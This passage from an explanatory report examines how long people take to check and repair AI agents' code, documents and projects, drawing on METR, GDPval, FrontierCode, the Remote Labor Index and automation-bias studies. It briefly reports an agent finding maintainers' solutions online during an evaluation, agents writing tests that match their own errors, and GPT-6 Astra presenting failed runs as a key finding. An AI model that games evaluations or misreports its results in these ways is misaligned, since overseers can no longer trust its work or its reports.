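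The maintainers also rated how close each pull request was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent. Human pull requests averaged about 90 percent, and around 85 percent of them scored at least 80. When METR counted any agent pull request rated above 80 percent as a success, the raw gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. So roughly a third of the raw gap came from work that maintainers considered nearly ready to merge.

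These ratings come closer than a yes or no to measuring correction effort, but they don't show how long the corrections would take. The last 20 percent might mean renaming a variable or spending all day finding a bug. METR suggests that a future study could time agents and people until each has a finished version. The agents METR tested had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. The results therefore describe first drafts fairly, but they are a poor guide to what an agent can produce with a reviewer's help.

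METR's two studies are also hard to compare with each other. The human solutions in the second study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first. Maintainers in the second study also ignored missing tests, which were a problem in nearly all of the first study's pull requests.

### A stricter pass mark

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of the same question for later models, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the Devin agent. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are tests, and a language model grades others, such as whether the code is readable. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion it must meet before the maintainer would merge it. Other solutions get a weighted score for the criteria they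 satisfy. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in version 1.1 also scores zero if the agent uses the internet unfairly, such as by consulting a source that contains the solution. METR had to exclude some runs in 2025 because its agent had found the maintainers' solutions on GitHub.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 42.8 percent. On version 1.1, they had scored 54.6 and 53.3 percent. The scores depend heavily on the standard, as HTER did when IBM's staff re-edited the GALE documents. The new version gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, it checks whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines could easily miss such an omission.

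FrontierCode's score measures whether a solution meets a standard, and solutions that fail can need very different amounts of repair. One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but a later change to the function might affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero, although a person who had spotted the problem could fix it in a minute or two. A solution with a deeply wrong design would also score zero, and might take longer to repair than to replace.

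### One line and two hours

A fault in a program can appear far from the line that causes it, whereas the words an editor changes in a translation are usually the ones that were wrong. Suppose an agent writes control software for the pump in the invented manual. An alarm should sound as soon as the pressure passes 16 bar, but occasionally it sounds several seconds late. A developer spends two hours reproducing the delay and following the readings through the program, and finds that one line clears the latest readings before the alarm has checked them all. The developer moves that line down one place, which the translation edit rate would count as a single edit.

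An edit count is nearly useless as a guide to the time spent on a single bug. The developer spent two hours on one edit, more than 100 times as long as it would take to correct a misspelled comment, which also counts as one edit. Correction times varied much less in Zaretskaya and colleagues' study of translation errors, where the slowest kind took about twice as long to fix as the quickest.

As with translations, edit counts can be too high when measured against somebody else's version. One of METR's 2025 issues required a function that extracts a piece of text without splitting emoji and other symbols made from several characters. The maintainer's version goes through the text and stops at the end of the requested piece. The agent's version first lists every boundary between symbols, then looks up the two it needs. Turning one version into the other would mean rewriting most of it, even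 where both return the same piece of text.

Programs have a great advantage over translations because developers can run them. If the agent had set the alarm at 60 bar, a test that simulates 17 bar would fail, however tired or trusting the reviewer was. An editor of the printed manual has no equivalent check. Tests can therefore consistently catch some of the errors that a fluent draft hides.

But the agent often writes the test itself. If it misread 16 as 60, it may put 60 in both the alarm and the test, and the test will pass. Lu and colleagues guard against one kind of worthless test by running the agent's tests on the original code, where they should fail. A test for an alarm at 60 bar would also fail there if the original program had no alarm. In METR's first study, one of the four pull requests that passed the maintainers' own tests still had a fault in its main function. Tests also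 help little with confusing code or missing documentation, which make up much of the repair work in both of METR's studies.

### Sending the work back

Developers often describe a problem to the agent and wait for a new version, whereas translators usually correct the errors they find themselves. This was already common in early 2025, when Claude was a named co-author of revisions to 88 of the 214 changed pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined (41.1 percent), and of 298 of the 873 later commits. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers could count only commits that carried Claude's name.

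When a developer asks an agent to repair code, the size of the change no longer shows how much work the developer did. The table compares two ways of repairing another invented pull request. In the first, the developer finds the cause and corrects it by hand. In the second, the developer describes the symptom, and the agent needs two attempts to fix it.

| | By hand | By instruction |
|---|---|---|
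| Reading the pull request | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Finding the cause, or describing the symptom | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Making the edit, or writing the instructions | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Checking the new versions | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total human time | 87 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Lines changed by a person | 1 | 0 |
| Lines changed in all | 1 | 40 |

The second repair scores zero if only the lines changed by a person are counted, and 40 times as high as the first if all changed lines are counted. It actually took 55 minutes of a person's time, nearly half of it spent on checking. An agent that rewrites 40 lines to fix a one-line fault also gives the developer 40 lines to read, any of which could contain a new error.

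A score that covers both kinds of repair has to add up the person's time over every round:

time to fix = time spent reading, diagnosing, instructing and checking in each round + time spent editing by hand

An agent's running time counts toward this sum only if the developer has to wait for it. If the developer starts another job in the meantime, the running time affects when the repair is ready but adds no human effort beyond switching between tasks.

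Commits and review comments leave out most of these quantities. The number of instructions would be easy to collect from an agent's logs, and would at least distinguish a draft that needed one round from one that needed six. But like an edit count, it doesn't measure the effort behind each item, since one instruction might be "fix the formatting" and another might come from two hours of diagnosis. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future studies record the whole process, from the first prompt to the decision to merge.

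### Timing the whole job

Another approach is to time the whole task rather than its separate steps. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 issues from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers recorded how long each issue took, so the times for work with AI include writing prompts, reading the results and repairing them.

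The issues took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), which shows that a tool can produce code quickly and still slow its users down. The trial doesn't show how long it takes to repair an agent's draft, because it measures the whole workflow and the developers could use AI for as much or as little of an issue as they liked.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher's re-analysis of the trial's public data, reproduced the 19 percent and found that another reasonable calculation gives 24. The first figure describes the typical ratio between times with and without AI, and gives a short issue as much influence as a long one. The second compares total hours. Two invented tasks show how far apart these can be:

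| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| Long task | 10 hours | 8 hours | 0.8 |
| Total | 11 hours | 9.5 hours | 0.86 |

The geometric mean of the two ratios is √(1.5 × 0.8), or about 1.10. By that measure, the work takes about 10 percent longer with AI, even though AI saves 14 percent of the hours. In METR's data, both calculations point to a slowdown. Lijo found little sign that the slowdown depended on the length of the issue, and attributes the difference between 19 and 24 percent mainly to greater variation in the times with AI.

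The result is also less certain than it looks because there were so few developers. A method designed for small groups gives an interval from −0.2 to 41.6 percent for the first figure, which just includes no effect. Each developer did each issue only once, either with or without AI, so nobody can tell how often the tools helped. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with the tools having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the issues.

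In the same data, developers recorded how long they spent fixing the pull request after a reviewer had seen it for 230 of the issues. The average was 14.9 minutes when they were allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they were not. The difference of 5.2 minutes was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.6 to 12.1 minutes.

This is less than METR's estimate of 42 minutes partly because the measurement starts later, after the developer had already checked the code, corrected it and decided that it was ready for review. Judging by the developers' forecasts, an issue took a little under two hours, so a slowdown of 19 to 24 percent comes to at least 20 minutes. The extra 5 minutes after review, even if they are real, can explain only a small part of that. A company that timed only the repairs its reviewers asked for would miss most of the extra time.

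### A later trial, and the trouble with timing agents

AI tools improved quickly after the first trial, and METR began another in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
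| Later trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers the later results unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users didn't take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part.

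The original trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or too daunting to attempt without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the later data, estimates that AI produced a 6 percent speedup overall and a 12 percent speedup on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving. If developers can partly tell in advance where AI will help, leaving those tasks out makes the average saving look too small.

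METR also had a difficulty that is more basic for anyone timing repairs. Some developers started an agent on one task, worked on something else until it finished, and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken them. If a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, leaves it to run for 40 minutes and spends 15 minutes checking the result, the task takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of human effort. A developer running three agents at once may not know which task a given minute belonged to. Timing translators was much simpler, because the draft was complete before they began and they edited one text at a time.

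Asking people for their impressions is no substitute for measurement. According to Lijo, the developers in the original trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. But METR has reasons to doubt the size of the estimates, including that its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

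METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoids several of these problems. All participants had the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours of active human time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

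The pilot timed people doing a whole task with an AI, so it doesn't isolate repair. The same design could measure repair if researchers randomly assigned maintainers drafts from two agents and recorded their active time until each pull request met a fixed standard. That standard would be hard to set, because acceptable code is harder to measure than a program's speed. METR's four maintainers would have rejected a third of the human work that their own projects had already accepted.

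## 2025 and 2026: the cost of finishing whole work tasks

Agents also produce spreadsheets, reports, floor plans and videos. Few of these come with tests that a computer can run, so a person has to decide whether the output is good enough to use, and repair it or redo the job if it isn't. The best-known benchmarks for this kind of work measure how often the output is good enough. To work out how much time an agent saves, users also need to know how long it takes to check the output and how much time they lose when it fails.

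### OpenAI's GDPval

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI describe a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on real work. The research group Epoch AI gives these examples: an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote in Excel, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes a PDF report on an insurance claim, and a government service representative answers an email about a retirement savings plan.

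The researchers tested seven models on 220 of the tasks. Experts in each occupation ranked the AI's work against a human professional's, with both unlabeled. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of the time. In the analysis of time savings, which covered only OpenAI's models, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent. Individual grades are noisy, since two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time.

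The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task and GPT-5 took about 4.5, so GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, rounded this kind of figure to "roughly 100x faster". This compares the time to finish a job with the time to produce a draft that nobody has read.

### Try, review, redo

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out a more realistic case. An expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough:

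expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the time to review the draft, w is the share of drafts that are good enough, and H is the time the task takes without AI. Graders took an average of 109 minutes over their first look at a task, which serves as the review time. For GPT-5, with 61 percent of drafts failing:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The speedup is 404 ÷ 360, or 1.12.

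The expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. If each draft has a 39 percent chance of being good enough, the expert will need an average of 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 drafts. Each takes 113.5 minutes to produce and review, so the average total is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, and the speedup is 1.39.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup if nobody checks | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
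|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o produced drafts the fastest, but it would have slowed its users down because so few of its drafts were good enough to use. Trying a model saves time only if w × H, the time that good drafts save, is larger than M + R, the time spent getting and reading a draft. With GPT-5's times, w has to be above 113.5 ÷ 404, or 28 percent. The same threshold applies to repeated tries.

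The figure for repeated tries depends on every new draft having the same chance of success. If a model can't do a task at all, no number of new drafts will help, and the expert could spend far longer reviewing them than the figure implies. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the expert could also spend less time than the figure implies, because someone who has read one bad draft can write better instructions for the next and will probably review it faster.

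The one-try speedup may be too high. Its calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, but the models won less often on longer tasks, so the tasks they failed would take longer than average to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes and the other half 688, which keeps the average at 404. If the model fails on 50 percent of the short tasks and 72 percent of the long ones, the average failure rate is still 61 percent. But the expert then spends an average of 278 minutes per task redoing failed work instead of 246, and the speedup falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

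The times are also uncertain. The 404 minutes come from the professionals' own reports, which other experts checked. The paper also gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the one-try speedup to 1.24. The review time comes from graders who had at least two pieces of work to compare, so reading a single draft might take less time, but someone who has to sign the report may check it more carefully than a grader would.

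### Worse than the expert's, but usable

Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often graders rated the model's work better than the professional's. This is a strange measure of whether a draft is good enough, because an employer would accept plenty of work that is slightly worse than an experienced professional's best effort.

The researchers had other experts re-rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A catastrophic draft was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as one giving a wrong diagnosis. In about 23 percent, the new expert preferred the model's work. The remaining 48 percent or so were "acceptable but subpar", the most common rating.

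If only the bad and catastrophic drafts need redoing, the failure rate is 0.61 × 0.29, or about 18 percent, and one try takes:

4.5 + 109 + 0.18 × 404 ≈ 186 minutes

That is a speedup of about 2.2, twice the published estimate, from the same drafts and the same review time. The difference comes entirely from how high a standard the user sets, much as it did between light and full post-editing.

The lower standard has risks that the formula leaves out. About 3 percent of the losing drafts, or nearly 2 percent of all drafts, were catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't include the cost of such mistakes. The analysis also assumes that every review is correct, although reviewers miss errors in AI work.

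### The time to repair a failed draft

An expert who finds a fault in a seven-hour report would normally fix it rather than throw the report away. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and before the researchers improved its instructions, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Removing the squares might take ten minutes, but the formula counts 404 minutes.

A better formula replaces H in the last term with F, the average time to repair a draft that failed:

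expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × F

Nobody measured F in GDPval, so we can only estimate how much its value matters. The table again uses the published failure rate of 61 percent.

| Time to repair a failed draft (F) | Share of the unaided time | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 minutes | 100% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 303 minutes | 75% | 298 minutes | 1.35 |
| 202 minutes | 50% | 237 minutes | 1.71 |
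| 101 minutes | 25% | 175 minutes | 2.31 |
| 0 minutes | 0% | 113.5 minutes | 3.56 |

With the same win rate, a model could be barely worth using or could more than double an expert's speed, depending on how much work its failed drafts still need. METR's staff estimated that agents' pull requests that failed their tests still needed about three-fifths of the original work. If that held for GPT-5's failed drafts, experts using it would work about 1.5 times as fast.

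The formula multiplies the repair time, F, by the failure rate, so halving either one saves the same amount. A developer could therefore help users as much by making faults easier to find and fix as by making the model fail half as often, but only the second change would improve the model's GDPval score.

F can also be larger than H. An expert may spend an hour trying to fix a spreadsheet, discover that its whole structure is wrong, and start again. This happens because experts often can't tell that a draft is beyond repair until they try to fix it.

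The last row shows the speedup if every draft were perfect. The expert would still spend 109 minutes reading each one, so the speedup could not exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. A faster model would hardly help, because even an instant draft would raise the limit only to 3.71. Raising it much further would require quicker reviews or a good reason to skip some of them.

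Lijo's version of the ceiling also includes the time spent specifying the task. GDPval's tasks came with complete instructions, which real work often lacks. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it had trouble working out what information it needed. Users spend time either writing a full brief or making more repairs later.

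All of these speedups are for GPT-5, a model from 2025. A stronger model should have a higher win rate. With an 80 percent win rate and the same times, one try would give a speedup of 2.1, even if the expert redid every failure from scratch. The maximum speedup would stay the same unless reviewing also became faster.

### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses real freelance projects in fields including 3D modelling, architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports a median of about 11.5 hours of human work per project and a median price of $200.

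The automation rate is the share of projects where human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025.

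Some news reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that this score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing. The later figure matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects, or about 15.8 percent.

The automation rate gives no partial credit. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center considers the work unprofessional. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures. Neither would count as a success, even though a jeweller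 might be able to reshape the prongs fairly quickly, while an architect would probably have to rebuild the 3D model of the bathroom.

The bathroom also shows why this kind of work is slow to review. The picture looks fine, and the reviewer has to open the 3D file to find out that the two don't match. The Center built an AI judge to save on human reviewers, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human reviewers did. The Center attributes the gap to the judge's weakness at operating professional software.

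GDPval's break-even rule gives a rough idea of what 15.8 percent is worth. Success rates on the RLI did not fall as projects got longer, so we can apply the overall rate to a project of median length, 11.5 hours or 690 minutes. If a freelancer redoes every failed project from scratch, trying Fable 5 first saves time only if the review takes less than 0.158 × 690, or 109 minutes. (That this equals GDPval's average review time is a coincidence.) But if repairing a failed project takes half as long as doing it from scratch, the same 109-minute review gives:

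109 + 0.842 × 345 ≈ 400 minutes

That would be a speedup of 1.7. An automation rate of 15.8 percent could therefore mean a large saving or none, depending on the repair time, which the index doesn't measure.

Part of the improvement since 2025 came from software doing some of the correcting. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project and the other models $50. Such a loop can replace human repair time with computing costs, although $150 is a lot to spend on a project when half the clients paid $200 or less for theirs.

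### Sixty-five percent of the rubric

Epoch AI gives partial credit. It tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results against the standards they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65 percent of the items on the grading rubric.

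*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported a second round in which none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent may leave more than 35 percent of the work to do, because the points may have come from the easier items. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

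A single error can take a lot of work to correct. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Correcting the limit means changing one number, but a person also has to realise that the finding is false, rerun the experiment, redo the analysis and rewrite the conclusions.

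Two hypothetical reports illustrate the same point. Each would take a researcher 480 minutes to write from scratch, and each meets 13 of 20 rubric items. The first has seven separate faults in its charts and layout, while the second fails seven items because of one wrong setting in an experiment.

| | Faulty charts and layout | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 65% | 65% |
| Good enough to publish | No | No |
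| Finding the faults | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Repairing them | 25 minutes | 210 minutes |
| Checking the new version | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 40 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Share of the original work | 8% | 63% |

A rubric could account for this by weighting each item by the time a person would need to fix it. The weights would still be estimates, and faults with a common cause would need to share one weight, since correcting the setting fixes all seven items at once.

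Hong and colleagues suggest that results like these help explain why AI has had less economic effect than one would expect from its benchmark scores. If an employee had submitted the AI's work on any of these tasks, it would have been rejected or sent back for revisions. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once a model reaches 100 percent. That threshold describes full automation well, but it matters less than they imply. The report with faulty charts fails, yet it would still save its author more than six hours, less the time spent reading the sound parts. A model that usually reaches 100 percent still needs a reviewer if nobody knows which drafts fall short.

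Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test useful, but it also makes the average score lower than it would be across all of Epoch's work.

### Timing the repair

To measure repair directly, researchers would have to give failed drafts to people who do that kind of work and time them until the result is acceptable. Because GDPval's unaided times are only self-reported, researchers would also have to time another group doing the same tasks from scratch, with tasks randomly assigned to the two conditions. Several people would have to do each task in each condition, since one expert can easily work twice as fast as another.

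The clock should count only active human time and record reviewing and repairing separately. It should keep running if the expert gives up on the draft and starts again.

The finished work needs a standard that the experts can't lower when they get tired. Lijo proposes that independent auditors check the final work from both conditions without knowing which condition produced it. They would count as a defect anything the task's owner would send back.

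Researchers have made parts of this measurement. Autodesk timed translators with and without drafts and had reviewers judge the results blind. Devatine and Abraham timed people correcting a model's accounting answers, but the answers were short and people could paste from an expert's version. METR counted active human time on a longer job in its November 2026 pilot, but did not time repair separately.

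Cost is a serious obstacle for tasks that take a full working day. If three experts separately did each of 100 GDPval tasks from scratch, this unaided group would need about 2,000 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues use median wages to calculate a cost of $361 a task, which comes to about $108,000 for the group. Repairing drafts would cost extra.

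## 2023 to 2026: errors that reviewers of AI work miss

Blind audits of finished work are worth paying for only if the people correcting it don't reliably catch the model's mistakes. Translators don't, but some of their habits, such as polishing a sentence before looking at its source, are peculiar to translation. Researchers in medicine and software have since planted errors in AI output and counted how many the professionals checking it missed. Other researchers chose a task they knew the model would get wrong and gave it to consultants.

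### Doctors' replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors each reviewed and edited 18 such drafts. Four contained a serious error. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one gave a stomach bug as the cause of a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

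PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the flawed AI drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 doctors, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. One doctor fixed all four errors. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent must have edited the draft but left the error in.

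Every doctor had a draft, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. A doctor writing alone might also have mistaken ketoacidosis for a virus. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant.

A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained to use AI critically still follow its errors. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of such training, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 23 percentage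 points. That gap includes both the harm from following bad advice and the loss of good advice, which the comparison group had.

Experience offers reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 45 percent among the most experienced.

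Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Presumably these errors are easier to catch because a misheard word often looks wrong on the page and the doctor remembers the conversation. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

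Hospitals mostly don't know which of these situations they are in. According to *From authoring to editing*, evaluations of AI note-writing tools measure documentation time and burden, but not whether clinicians catch the tools' errors.

### Programmers with an AI's review to start from

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, included an unaided group, which Biro's simulation lacked. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, from duplicated code to faulty logic, and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch and a third from a review by GPT-4. The rest started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted issue and had presented as AI output.

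| | No review to start from | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes taken (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes taken (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted issues. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest, the rate they achieved alone, they would have found about 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5, or 71 percent. That estimate is generous because it assumes that GPT-4 and people don't tend to spot the same issues. They found 50 percent, so they added very little of their own. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to where the developers looked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented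 on 371 and stayed close to the lines it had flagged.

The extra issues in the GPT-4 group were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated GPT-4's own additions at 1.6 and the planted issues at 2.2. In one program, the function that converts numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16, and GPT-4 missed the error.

With 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Its statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's review having either halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The differences in time were not significant either, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Even a complete and correct review didn't make the work noticeably faster, because the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

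Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished, so that it can't steer the search. The automated review can still catch problems the person missed. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT found only 10 percent of the quality issues that human reviewers had reported in 240 pull requests, but about 40 percent of its additional comments pointed to real problems. The models in both experiments are well behind those of late 2026, which should find more, but reviewers may not search the rest of the code any harder as a result.

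Companies have found that AI comments take time to read. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in which showing reviewers AI-written patches lengthened reviews by 5.5 percent. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches. When Meta then hid the patches from reviewers by default, the extra time disappeared. Review time doesn't measure how careful a review is, though, and a longer review may be a more careful one.

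### Consultants on a task chosen to defeat the model

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the D3 Institute at Harvard, recounts a randomized trial that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. One task was a brand strategy case in which the spreadsheets pointed to one answer and clues in the interview notes pointed to another. The researchers had picked this case because GPT-4 handled it badly, although it looked like ordinary consulting work. Lijo gives the times alongside the results.

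| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Averaged over the two AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than an unaided group doing the same task, so the model's help did lower accuracy. The more instruction consultants had in using the model, the faster and less accurate they were. The instruction may have made them trust the model more, or it may just have made them use it more.

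On a product-development task that suited GPT-4, consultants with the model worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 percent higher. A firm could therefore gain overall from using it as long as tasks like the brand case are rare or someone recognises them, but the consultants had no obvious way to tell which kind of task they had.

### How long a check is worth

Nobody should check everything for ever, so some missed errors are the price of a sensible decision. Lijo uses a model from the theory of search, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s, to work out how much checking is worthwhile. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

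chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer takes to find an existing error. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63 percent of errors in 5 minutes, 86 percent in 10 and 95 percent in 15. In each further 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63 percent of the remaining errors, so each period turns up fewer errors than the one before.

Suppose that a share q of drafts contain an error, that repairing one takes R minutes, and that missing one costs somebody c minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly q ÷ κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. That minute is worth spending only if the expected saving is more than a minute, which means:

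q > κ ÷ (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 (a mistake that takes ten hours to undo), the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 percent. If a smaller share of drafts is wrong, the reviewer should approve them without reading them.

Above the threshold, the reviewer should stop once the chance that an undiscovered error remains has fallen to 0.85 percent, because the next minute would no longer pay for itself. That gives:

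best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

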